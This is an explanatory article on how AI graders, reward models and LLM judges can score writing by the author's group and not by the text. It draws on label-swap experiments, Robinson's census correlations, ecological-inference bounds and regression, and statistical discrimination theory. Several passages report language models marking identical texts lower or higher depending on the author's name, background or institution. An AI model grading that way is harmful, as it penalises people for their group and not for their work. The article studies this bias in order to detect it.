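# Ecological inference errors in AI graders, reward models and LLM judges

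## What is an ecological inference error in a grader?

An AI grader makes an ecological inference error when it grades a piece of writing based on what it associates with the writer's group instead of on the writing itself. "Ecological inference" is an old term in statistics for reasoning from groups to their members. The term is not yet established as a name for this fault in AI graders, and only part of the statistical theory carries over exactly.

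The error is easiest to see when a grader gives the same text two different marks. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current language models to rate the writing quality of four short texts of his own from 0 to 10. Between requests he changed only the file name, which credited the text to Sergey in some runs and to Chen in others. For an extract from a popular book, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave Chen 0.35 points less than Sergey on average. That gap is small on the full scale but larger relative to the marks Argon gave, which all fell between 4.2 and 6.8. Popov sent each request 152 times because a single mark can be half a point above or below the average.

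On an economics exam answer, the same model gave Chen 0.24 points *more*. A fixed deduction for the name cannot explain both results. An expectation that varies with the type of document might, and so might something unrelated to groups. Popov's method, a label swap, changes only the stated author of a text and compares the scores. It can show that the name changed the score, but not why it did.

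A group cue is anything that suggests the author's group, such as a name, an affiliation, a source label or a dialect. The group prior is the grader's estimate of quality based on the group alone, before it reads the text. The individual evidence is the evidence of quality in the text itself. A score can depend on both, and giving some weight to the group is not always a mistake.

### Graders, judges and reward models

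Three kinds of system score writing, and the word "evaluator" covers them all.

An automated grader takes a student's work and returns a mark. In the mathematics marking that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines, the grader receives one student's solution, a reference answer and a rubric, and must make fine decisions about partial credit, such as how many marks to deduct for a missing step. Several organisations that run standardised language tests already use automated assessment, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?*, and a result can affect whether someone may study, work or live in another country. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported that universities are also looking for ways to reduce the pressure on their markers.

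An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an output or to choose the better of two. It needs no special training. Popov's whole instruction asked for a number with one decimal place and no explanation. The judge processes everything in the prompt, including any group cues. The service Popov used to access his models strips the names from uploaded files, so he typed the file name into the prompt to give it to the model along with the document. In 2026, Popov notes, the editorial boards of leading economics journals adopted Refine.ink, an AI refereeing service, to check manuscripts before publication.

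A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, which developers then use to train or select the outputs of other models. It learns from pairs. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the developers collect many such choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method, sets out the usual recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

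P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Adding five to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer.

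People do not have to say why they chose an answer, and the formula has no term for their reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two consequences among the limits of the approach: the model combines every dimension of quality into one number, and longer answers tend to score higher. Length is not a group cue, but any feature that regularly accompanies the chosen answers, including a manner of writing, can raise the reward in the same way.

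### Robinson's census tables

*Information in Ecological Inference* (King, Rosen and Tanner, 2004) defines ecological inference as extracting clues about how individuals behave from information about groups. Researchers use it when they cannot observe the individuals. For example, nobody can now survey the voters of Weimar Germany, and the secret ballot hides how any one person voted, but counts by district survive. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relation found between groups also holds between individuals. Hanan Selvin named the fallacy in 1958, according to a passage by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011). The psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described the mistake in 1939.

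W. S. Robinson's 1950 sociology paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* made the error famous. Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which covered about 97 million people aged ten and over, to measure how illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth. He calculated each correlation from individuals, then from the percentages for states, and then from the percentages for the Census Bureau's nine regions.

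| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the group figures exaggerate a relation that does exist among individuals. For foreign birth they reverse it. Robinson's counts work out at 9.9% illiterate among the foreign-born and 3.1% among the native-born, yet the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and corrected −0.526 to about −0.46. The reversal stands.)

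The sign of a correlation can flip between individuals and states. In an invented example, state A is 20% foreign-born and state B is 2%, and 10% of immigrants in both are illiterate. Among the native-born, 1% are illiterate in A and 6% in B. The overall illiteracy rate is then 2.8% in A and about 6.1% in B. Immigrants are more often illiterate than the native-born within each state, but the state with more immigrants has the lower rate because immigrants have settled where the native-born are more literate. Someone comparing only the states' overall rates would mistake the effect of native-born schooling for an effect of immigration.

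Robinson traced the trouble to what a percentage leaves out. New England had 76,000 Black residents in his table and 244,000 people who could not read. Those two totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black residents from none to all 76,000; the census had counted 4,000. State and regional percentages come from such totals alone, while the individual correlation depends on the cells inside the table, which the totals do not fix. He also put the relation into an equation:

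r_e = k₁r − k₂r_w

The correlation between areas (r_e) equals the correlation among all individuals (r) times one weight, minus the average correlation among individuals inside the areas (r_w) times another. The weights depend on how strongly the two traits cluster by area. When r_w is large enough, r_e is negative even though r is positive, as happened with foreign birth. Most of what follows about AI evaluators depends on the distinction between within-group variation (among the members of one group) and between-group variation (among the averages of different groups).

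Two variables can correlate almost perfectly when averaged by group, yet hardly at all across individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a county-level study of infant mortality, includes a small made-up data set in which the correlation is 0.998 for the group averages and −0.07 for the individual values.

Later statisticians are less strict than Robinson, who concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) points out that not every inference from group data is a fallacy. It uses the example of the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace won over a third of the vote in the states of the former Confederacy. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes. Anyone who concluded that Black voters rejected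 him would have been right, since only 0.3% of Black voters in a survey of the region reported voting for him. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations. The same reasoning would suggest that Black voters were his base there, but his support came from white voters. The county data alone don't show which state's pattern is misleading; observers knew from the politics of the time. Bounds and regression methods can narrow the uncertainty, but they also need assumptions from outside the group totals.

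### Where the error enters

An AI evaluator, the developer who decides whether to trust it, and the auditor who checks it for bias can each draw wrong conclusions about individuals from facts about groups.

The evaluator errs when it grades an output by the group its author belongs to, as Argon may have done with the book extract. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) recounts an early test by Warr, who gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical samples of student writing with different student profiles attached. Scores were lower when the profile mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. Prestige can raise scores. In an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, summarised in *Prestige over merit* (2025), language models told strong papers from weak ones but still rated the same paper higher under a top male author or an elite institution than with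 no name on it. Language models can also pick up a student's background from writing style alone, a possibility that *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests.

This is ecological inference only by analogy. A statistician reasons from group totals because data on individuals are missing, whereas the grader has the whole essay in its input. The grader's associations with a name ordinarily come from training on many separate texts, not from a table of group averages, so Robinson's equation cannot be applied. The analogy holds in that the grader still reasons from a group to a member, who may be unlike the group. The analogy is closer when an evaluator's expectation does come from averages, such as a university's place in a ranking, and the paper itself hardly affects the score.

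Developers can also make this error when the groups are prompts rather than authors' backgrounds. Suppose a developer compares a judge's scores with trusted labels, finds decent overall agreement, and then uses the judge to choose between individual answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts drew poor answers from every model, and both the judge and the labels gave those answers low scores. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help the judge pick the best of four answers. Landesberg warns of "ecological-fallacy effects" in the overall number, and the statistics apply exactly, because a correlation over all the data mixes between-group with within-group agreement, and the developer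 needs the second. Unlike in Robinson's problem, the individual scores are available, so the developer can avoid the error by calculating the correlation within prompts.

In its strict form, the error is to draw conclusions about individual scores from averages alone. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three LLM judges agreed on how to rank the experimental settings. Case by case, however, each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average score of three human annotators. Inferring from the stable ranking that the individual scores are sound would be what Selvin called the ecological fallacy. Noise in the human scores may explain some of the weak correlation. On comprehensiveness, the annotators' agreement was 0.09 on a scale where zero is chance, and no judge could closely match such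 a noisy average. Averaging over raters can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, comparing LLM judges with the raters' pooled label often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people.

Auditors face a related problem when they find that essays by poorer students get lower marks on average. The evaluator may be giving different marks to equally good essays, or the essays themselves may differ, and the average is the same either way. Score gaps between social groups are well documented and persistent. *Content vs. Form* (2026) tries to divide one such gap into a part due to what students write and a part due to how they write it. It has a language model rewrite the essays and then scores the new versions. The paper presents the result as a decomposition of the gap and does not claim that it is a causal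 estimate.

Whether the auditor's error is strictly ecological depends on the data. An auditor who has only school or district averages, and infers from them how the evaluator treated individual students, faces exactly the problem Robinson described. An auditor who has every essay and score still lacks a trustworthy measure of each essay's quality. The problem is then the ordinary one of separating cause from confounding, and ecological inference is only a helpful comparison.

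An average gap near zero can mislead an auditor as badly as a large one. Argon's scores for Chen and Sergey differ by only 0.05 points when averaged over all four of Popov's texts. An auditor with only that number would probably clear the model, even though someone named Chen who submitted the book extract would score 0.35 points lower than Sergey.

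## What can group figures reveal about one member?

An auditor may suspect that a conference favours papers from highly ranked universities but know only how many papers it received, how many came from those universities, and how many it accepted. Robinson's state percentages posed the same problem. Statisticians have since worked out how much one can prove from such totals alone, and what one must assume to conclude more.

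### One equation, two unknowns

Call a paper "ranked" if it comes from a ranked university. Let x be the share of ranked papers and t the share of all papers that the conference accepts. The auditor knows both. The unknowns are r, the acceptance rate of ranked papers, and u, the acceptance rate of unranked papers. They obey the accounting identity:

t = x·r + (1 − x)·u

Every accepted paper is either ranked or unranked, so the overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size. This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the referees do. Kuriwaki and McCartan prove the identity for any number of groups.

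One equation cannot fix two unknowns, and data from more conferences do not help by themselves. Tam Cho and Manski (2008) point out in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* that each new voting precinct adds one equation and two unknowns.

### What the totals prove

Duncan and Davis showed in 1953 that totals can still rule out many answers. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, 60 of them ranked, and accepts 50. At most 50 ranked papers can have got in, because the conference accepted only 50 papers altogether. At least 10 must have got in, because the 40 unranked papers cannot fill 50 places. The ranked acceptance rate therefore lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17% and 83%. The unranked papers take whatever places remain, which could be none or all 40, so their rate lies anywhere from 0% to 100%. In general, the bounds on the ranked rate are

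max(0, (t − (1 − x)) / x) ≤ r ≤ min(1, t / x)

and swapping x with 1 − x gives the bounds on u.

The two rates also constrain each other. For this conference the identity rearranges to u = 1.25 − 1.5r, so each ten-point rise in the ranked rate lowers the unranked rate by fifteen points. The unranked rate could be anywhere from 0%, if 83% of ranked papers got in, to 100%, if 17% did. The totals are therefore compatible with extreme favouritism towards either group, and also with equal acceptance rates of 50%.

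Bounds tend to be tighter for a large group than for a small one. Duncan and Davis's example, which Tam Cho and Manski reproduce, concerned working women in Chicago in 1940. Of these women, 33,674 were in domestic service, but only 27,601 were non-white. At least 6,073 white women were therefore in domestic service, and the rate among white women lay between 1.6% and 8.8%. Among non-white women, the rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

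Totals for smaller groups can narrow the bounds a great deal. Suppose the same 100 papers went to two tracks of 50. One track received only ranked papers and accepted 35. The other received 10 ranked and 40 unranked papers and accepted 15. Then between 35 and 45 of the 60 ranked papers were accepted. That puts the ranked rate between 58% and 75% and the unranked rate between 12.5% and 37.5%, so ranked papers must have had the higher rate overall. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, recommends working out the bounds for each unit and then averaging them. Many researchers had used only the grand totals, which gives wider bounds, and King thinks this partly explains why bounds had a reputation for being useless.

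The reputation is partly deserved. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, observe that the bounds for different groups almost always overlap in practice. Even narrow bounds apply to a rate, so they show whether a particular paper was accepted only if the conference accepted every paper or none.

### Goodman's regression

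Anyone who wants a single estimate instead of a range has to add an assumption. The statistician Leo Goodman described the best-known one in 1953. Suppose ranked papers have the same acceptance rate at every venue, apart from random variation, and unranked papers do too. This is the constancy assumption. The accounting identity then becomes the equation of a straight line:

t = u + (r − u)·x

The analyst plots each venue's overall acceptance rate against its share of ranked papers and fits a line. The line's height at a share of 0 estimates the acceptance rate for unranked papers, and its height at a share of 1 estimates the rate for ranked papers.

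If three venues have ranked shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and acceptance rates of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.44, a straight line fits all three points exactly. The acceptance rate rises by 0.09 for every 0.3 of ranked share, so the line runs from 0.20 at a ranked share of 0 to 0.50 at a ranked share of 1. Goodman's regression therefore gives estimated acceptance rates of 20% for unranked papers and 50% for ranked ones.

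That perfect fit is no evidence for the constancy assumption. The same totals would arise if every venue accepted both groups at the same rate, and that rate was higher at venues with more ranked papers. They would also arise if every venue favoured *unranked* papers by ten points. The last three columns below each give the ranked rate, then the unranked rate.

| Ranked share | Overall rate | Constant rates | Equal treatment | Unranked papers favoured |
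|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50%, 20% | 26%, 26% | 18%, 28% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 50%, 20% | 35%, 35% | 30%, 40% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 50%, 20% | 44%, 44% | 42%, 52% |

These three accounts differ in one unknown number. Suppose that as the ranked share grows, the acceptance rates of ranked and unranked papers rise at the same pace, and let w be the total rise between a venue with no ranked papers and a venue with only ranked papers. The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates at each venue is then 0.30 − w. Goodman's regression sets w to zero, equal treatment requires w to be 0.30, and w is 0.40 in the last column of the table.

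The totals limit w only because no rate can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) base a method on that fact in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*. If the straight-line pattern holds for every possible ranked share, their formula allows w for these venues to be anything from −0.2 to 0.5, so the gap could be anywhere from 20 points against ranked papers to 50 points in their favour. On real data sets that met the method's conditions and had known answers, it narrowed the Duncan–Davis bounds by about 45% on average and still captured the truth more than 97% of the time.

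The regression allows rates to vary from venue to venue, as long as the variation is unrelated to the ranked share. But the regression cannot show whether this condition holds. As *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina, 2015) explains, the fitting procedure always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the group shares, even when the groups' true rates depend on those shares.

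Goodman had warned that the method was justified only "in very special circumstances". But according to King, it became one of the two methods that expert witnesses used most in American voting-rights cases, after the Supreme Court endorsed it in 1986.

The equal-treatment account came from one such case, a lawsuit over Los Angeles County's electoral districts. Freedman, Klein and colleagues, who were consultants to the county, describe it in *Ecological regression and voting rights* (1990). The plaintiffs used Goodman's regression to argue that Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents voted differently. Freedman and colleagues answered with a "neighbourhood model", which assumes that the two groups vote alike within each precinct.

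A version of the neighbourhood model fits the same line to the same data as Goodman's regression. In one precinct with 50 Hispanic and 450 other registered voters, both methods predicted 42.5 votes for Feliciano, a Hispanic candidate for sheriff. The regression attributed 9.2 of those votes to Hispanic voters, and the neighbourhood model attributed 4.25. In another race, the regression estimated that 231% of Hispanic voters supported one candidate.

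Because the ballot was secret, no one could check which method was right about Feliciano, but both could be tested on party registration, which was known. Among registered voters, 66.8% of Hispanics and 53.5% of others were Democrats, a gap of about 13 points. Goodman's regression put the gap at 30 points. The neighbourhood model's estimate of 6.5 points was closer, but only about half the true gap.

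It also has a logical weakness. King points out that if it holds for one set of units, it generally fails when someone combines those units. For example, if the three venues are the same size and each treats both groups alike, the pooled acceptance rates are 38.6% for ranked papers and 31.4% for unranked ones, because more of the ranked papers went to the lenient venues.

### What King added

King's book combined the bounds with the regression. For each venue, the possible pairs of rates (r, u) form a line across a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. For the conference with 100 papers, the line runs from (0.17, 1) to (0.83, 0). King assumes that the true pairs for all the venues form a single cluster in the square, following a two-dimensional normal distribution cut off at the edges. The method uses all the lines to estimate the cluster's centre and spread, then estimates where each venue's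 pair falls on its line. If the cluster's centre were at about 55% for ranked papers and 42% for unranked ones, the estimate for the 100-paper conference would be close to those figures, because its line passes almost through that point.

This gives an estimate for every unit, with a measure of uncertainty, and never produces an impossible figure such as 231%. In some places the bounds alone narrow the range considerably. In one Pennsylvania precinct in King's data, 88% of the voting-age population was Hispanic and turnout was 19%, so Hispanic turnout had to be between roughly 7% and 21%.

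King's basic model still needs Goodman's assumption. It draws every venue's rates from the same cluster, whatever the venue's ranked share. Rates can therefore vary, but not systematically with the share, and Kuriwaki and McCartan show that Goodman's regression requires the same condition. King's book includes extensions for cases where the condition fails, and he concedes in the preface that no method will be accurate every time.

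The title implied more than that and drew a sharp response. In *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1998), Freedman and three colleagues tested the method on data with known answers. They found that King's estimates were far from the truth and similar to those of Goodman's regression, while the neighbourhood model was more accurate. They also found that the diagnostics meant to warn users when the assumptions fail were unreliable. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King welcomed the debate but complained of misrepresentation.

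Later work supports critics of King's method on the central issue. Tam Cho and Manski cite simulations in which the method and ordinary regression gave nearly identical estimates in the vast majority of cases. Kuriwaki and McCartan credit King's use of the bounds with more precise estimates when data are limited, but that precision doesn't help if the groups' rates depend on their shares.

### Covariates and confounders

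The newest research treats that dependence as a problem of confounding. In the three-venue example, academic field could be a confounder if some fields accept more papers of every kind and also attract more submissions from ranked universities. An auditor who knows each venue's field can compare venues within a field, which may remove the misleading pattern.

McCartan and Kuriwaki formally state the condition, which they call coarsening at random. Among units with the same covariates (the background characteristics the analyst controls for), each group's average rate must not depend on the group's share of the unit or on the unit's size. They consider the condition implausible without covariates. In voting data, it would then mean that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural county.

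Adding covariates has a drawback, because the estimate depends on differences in group shares among otherwise similar units. Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate this with the misleading county figures for George Wallace's vote in 1968. Controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would make the condition more believable, but that share predicts the county's later Black population so closely that little variation would be left for the regression.

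Kuriwaki and McCartan tested how much covariates help in practice, using North Carolina's voter file, which lists the race and party of more than five million people and so gives the true answer. In the file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method, given only precinct totals, estimated a gap of 72 points. A newer method that controlled for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university reduced the error by about six points.

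They also used ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020 to study ticket splitting, which means voting for different parties' candidates on one ballot. The methods mostly underestimated it. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House of Representatives. The regression line gave estimates of 9% for Biden's voters and 102% for Trump's.

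Both sets of errors exaggerate how well group membership predicts behaviour, as Goodman's regression did with party registration in Los Angeles, and for similar reasons. People who live where their group is concentrated differ from members of the same group elsewhere, and the places with extreme shares have the most influence on the ends of the regression line. All of this evidence comes from American politics, so acceptance rates or essay marks may not behave the same way, but it is still a reason to distrust a large group difference inferred from totals.

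The data can sometimes reveal when the condition fails. Estimates outside the Duncan–Davis bounds are a warning sign, and McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a formal test. But they say the test is approximate and has limited power, so passing it is only weak evidence that the condition holds.

Kuriwaki and McCartan prefer a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly a missing confounder would have to be related to both the group shares and the outcome to overturn the result. For party registration in North Carolina, leaving out any one of the measured covariates would add less than ten points of bias. They therefore remain confident that a racial gap exists, even though their estimate of its size is too high. For the Wallace vote, leaving out the state could add nearly 100 points of bias. Judging whether a strong enough confounder is actually missing requires knowledge of the subject.

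### From group rates to one paper

A developer might build the estimates from the three venues, 50% for ranked papers and 20% for unranked ones, into an AI evaluator as its group prior for new submissions. If each venue in fact accepts both groups at the same rate, knowing the author's university doesn't help predict a paper's chances once the venue is known. The evaluator would then overestimate the chances of every ranked paper and underestimate those of every unranked one. At the venue that accepts 44% of papers, its prior for an unranked paper would be 24 points too low. The developer could not discover this error from the venues' totals, because the estimates fit them perfectly. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) gives the general reason, which is that the assumptions concern individuals and the data needed to test them directly are missing.

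Even if the estimates are right, they reveal little about a particular paper. Half of the ranked papers are not accepted. Among random pairs of one ranked and one unranked paper where only one was accepted, the accepted paper is the unranked one a fifth of the time. An evaluator that always preferred the ranked paper would get that fifth wrong.

Individual records make these methods unnecessary. As King notes, someone who has them can count how many members of each group had each outcome. A conference that stores its decisions with its authors' affiliations could do this in minutes, though an outside auditor often does not know which group each author belongs to. The count would give correct acceptance rates for both groups, but the evaluator would still have to use the paper itself to judge whether the next submission from a ranked university is good.

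## When is it right to use an author's group?

A referee who has only skimmed a paper can often judge it more accurately by also considering the usual quality of papers from the same university. This is the best argument for letting an evaluator use group information, and it can be written as a formula that can also be used to calculate when the practice does harm.

### The case for using the group

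Suppose papers from one group of universities have an average quality of 6 on a ten-point scale, and papers from another group average 5. Within each group, quality varies around the average with a standard deviation of τ. A reading of one paper misses its true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow the normal curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

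estimate = λ × reading + (1 − λ) × μ, where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here μ is the average of the author's group and λ is the evidence weight. A high reading can come from a good paper or from a lucky error. When errors are larger, more of a high reading is probably luck, so the estimate should move further towards the group average.

The table shows the estimates for two papers that the reader scores at 7, one from each group, when τ is 1.

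| Reading error σ | Evidence weight λ | Estimate if the group averages 6 | Estimate if the group averages 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 6.80 | 6.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 6.94 | 6.88 | 0.06 |

The gap is (1 − λ) times the difference between the group averages, so it is the same whether the reading is 7 or 3. Finding a half-point difference by swapping labels doesn't prove a mistake, because that could be the correct adjustment for a very noisy reader. For a careful reader, it would be about eight times too large.

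Knowing an author's group improves accuracy only slightly. When σ is 1, the reading alone has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1, and the formula reduces it to 0.71. But if the groups are the same size, a referee who doesn't know the author's group can reduce the error to about 0.75 by moving every reading towards the overall average of 5.5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving readings towards an average. Knowing the group reduces the remaining error by only about 5%, and by less than 1% when σ is 0.25.

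Averaging several readings also helps. If sixteen independent readings each have an error of 1, their average has an error of 0.25. Repeated requests to one AI model are not fully independent, because the model may make the same mistake each time, but averaging them still reduces the random part of the error.

The formula goes back to the 1920s and Truman Kelley, an American psychologist who worked on mental tests. Kelley wanted to estimate a person's "true score", the average they would get over many equivalent tests. His equation multiplies the observed score by the test's reliability and adds the group's average multiplied by one minus the reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, which is τ² / (τ² + σ²), or λ. Statisticians call the results regressed scores because they move towards the group's average. If two pupils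 get the same mark but belong to groups with different averages, Kelley's equation gives them different estimated true scores.

These estimates are correct on average for each group, but not for papers of a given true quality. When σ is 1, papers whose true quality is 7 receive an average estimate of 6.5 if they come from the stronger group and 6 if they come from the weaker one. Papers better than their group's average tend to be underestimated in both groups, but at any given true quality, papers from the weaker group receive lower estimates on average.

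### Statistical discrimination

Economists applied the same reasoning to hiring. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cannot observe an applicant's skill directly combines a test score with information about the applicant's group. *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018) contrasts this with the taste-based discrimination in Gary Becker's 1957 work, in which employers simply prefer one group to another.

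Phelps's model also covers two groups with equal average skill, if the test is more informative for one of them. The employer then responds more strongly to that group's scores, so its high scorers earn more than equally high scorers from the other group, and its low scorers earn less. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that the two groups would still earn the same on average. As *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) recounts, they concluded that Phelps's model "does not constitute economic discrimination, statistical or otherwise". They reserved the term for cases where equally productive groups receive different average pay because employers have better information about one of them.

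Aigner and Cain's objection is not very reassuring when an evaluator's scores decide who passes. Suppose two groups of essays both have an average quality of 5 and a spread of 1. The reading error is 0.5 for the first group and 1 for the second, perhaps because the evaluator is less familiar with the second group's dialect. The formula gives both groups an average estimate of 5, but it pulls the second group's estimates closer to that average, so fewer of them are high. With a pass mark of 6, about 13% of the first group and 8% of the second pass, although 16% of each group deserve to.

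A group's poor reputation also hurts its members more when evidence about individuals is noisy. Mishra (2026), in *Degrees of Devaluation*, uses the formula to study Indian graduates after a boom in private colleges made employers less sure what a degree was worth. (Mishra's λ is the weight on the group, the reverse of its meaning here.) If employers know less about individual graduates from disadvantaged castes and tribes, the same fall in the perceived quality of degrees should lower those graduates' wages more. In survey data on 79,904 people, graduates from other groups who entered the job market after 2004 earned about 9% less in districts with many new colleges than comparable graduates elsewhere. Graduates from the disadvantaged groups faced a further penalty of about 34%, which had not existed before the boom. Mishra does not claim to have isolated the cause, so these results are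 consistent with the theory but do not test the formula itself.

### When using the group is an error

The formula gives the best estimate only if μ, τ and σ are right and the evaluator's task is to estimate quality. An evaluator can get any of these wrong.

**The group averages are wrong.** Economists call this inaccurate statistical discrimination, a term from work by Aislinn Bohren, Kareem Haggag, Alex Imas and Devin Pope. Suppose an evaluator assumes averages of 6 and 5 when both groups really average 5.5. With σ at 1, it overrates one group by 0.25 and underrates the other by the same amount. Its typical error is 0.75, compared with 0.71 if it had used the correct average. Assuming a one-point difference that doesn't exist increases error about as much as using a real one reduces it.

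In an experiment published in 2019, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg found signs of such mistaken beliefs among users of a question-and-answer site. They posted from accounts that appeared to belong to men or women. Other users rated the women's posts lower than the men's when the accounts were new, but higher when the accounts had a record of good ratings. The researchers concluded that mistaken beliefs best explained this reversal. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) cites the site's users as an example of people who misjudge the abilities of women and men.

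Better evidence about individuals usually makes a false belief about their group matter less. Escudé and colleagues give the example of workers who are either productive or not. If an employer knows nothing about individuals, average pay depends only on the share of workers the employer believes to be productive, but if the employer can see who is productive, average pay depends only on the true share.

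Between those extremes, however, more information can widen a gap, as Escudé and colleagues show. Suppose half the papers in each of two groups are good, but a referee believes that only 10% are good in one group and 1% in the other. Before reading anything, the referee's estimates differ by 9 percentage points. A reading that classifies ten papers in eleven correctly raises the average estimate to about 27% for the first group but only 5% for the second, because the referee still thinks a good reading from the second group is probably an error. The gap has grown to 22 points. In the normal-curve formula, the gap always shrinks as the reading improves, but a grader that sorts work into "pass" and "fail" may be closer to this example.

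**An evaluator can give the group too much weight even after a careful reading.** It might have a reading error of only 0.25 but still set λ at 0.5, as if the error were 1. Even if the group averages are correct, identical texts from the two groups then get scores that differ by 0.5 instead of 0.06, and the typical error is about 0.52, twice what it would be if the evaluator ignored the group and trusted its reading.

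**The evaluator counts the group twice.** Suppose a first reader scores two papers at 7, adjusts for each author's group, and passes on estimates of 6.5 and 6. If a second evaluator treats those as unadjusted scores and adjusts again, they become 6.25 and 5.5, and the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.75. The same thing can happen within a single judge if the author's name affects how it reads the argument and then, separately, the final score. It can also happen if the evaluator treats a university, an email address and a list of famous co-authors as three separate pieces of evidence when they all reflect one fact about the author.

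**An author's group is a poor choice of reference because every author belongs to many groups.** A paper might come from a university whose papers average 6, a department whose papers average 6.5, and a first-year doctoral student whose peers average 5. With a reading of 7 and λ at 0.5, the estimate is 6.5, 6.75 or 6, depending on which group the evaluator uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. But narrow groups have few members, so their averages are uncertain. They also tend to be more uniform, which gives the average more weight. If τ falls to 0.5 while σ stays at 1, λ falls to 0.2 and the group average gets 80% of the weight. The problem is worse with an AI evaluator, because it picks up its expectations in training and nobody explicitly chooses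 the group.

**The task is to mark this output.** Kelley's equation estimates what a person would score on average over many tests, which is useful when choosing someone for a long course of study. An exam mark or an essay prize usually rewards what the person wrote on this occasion, not their general ability. A brilliant essay by a usually weak student should get a high mark even if the student would probably never write another.

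When a grader's reading of an essay is noisy, the average for the author's group can improve the estimate of that essay's quality. Anyone who objects to using the average then has to argue that a mark should depend only on the work, even if that makes the mark less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how strong that kind of objection is.

### Is it fair to judge a person by statistics?

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, 499 of whom had paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random for the price of a ticket, the probability that he did not pay is 50.1%. Civil courts normally decide on the balance of probabilities, yet most people think it would be wrong to find against him on that evidence alone. A more extreme ratio does not obviously help, because even if 990 spectators had not paid, it would still seem unfair to the ten who had.

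One explanation, from David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, is that the attendance figures are not sensitive to what this man did, since they would have been the same if he had bought a ticket. An eyewitness who saw him climb the fence would probably have reported something else if he had walked through the gate. A group prior has the same defect in grading, because a student who writes a better essay changes the grader's reading of it but not the school's average.

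Other philosophers think the wrong lies in how the judgement treats the person. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club mistook the historian John Hope Franklin for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin, who was Black, was hosting a dinner there the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Most Black men in the club may well have been staff, so statistics may have supported her guess. Rima Basu argues that such a belief can still wrong someone. Benjamin Eidelson holds that treating people as individuals requires giving proper weight to the choices by which they have shaped their own lives. A grader that marks down a careful essay because of where its author went to school does not give the author's choices that weight.

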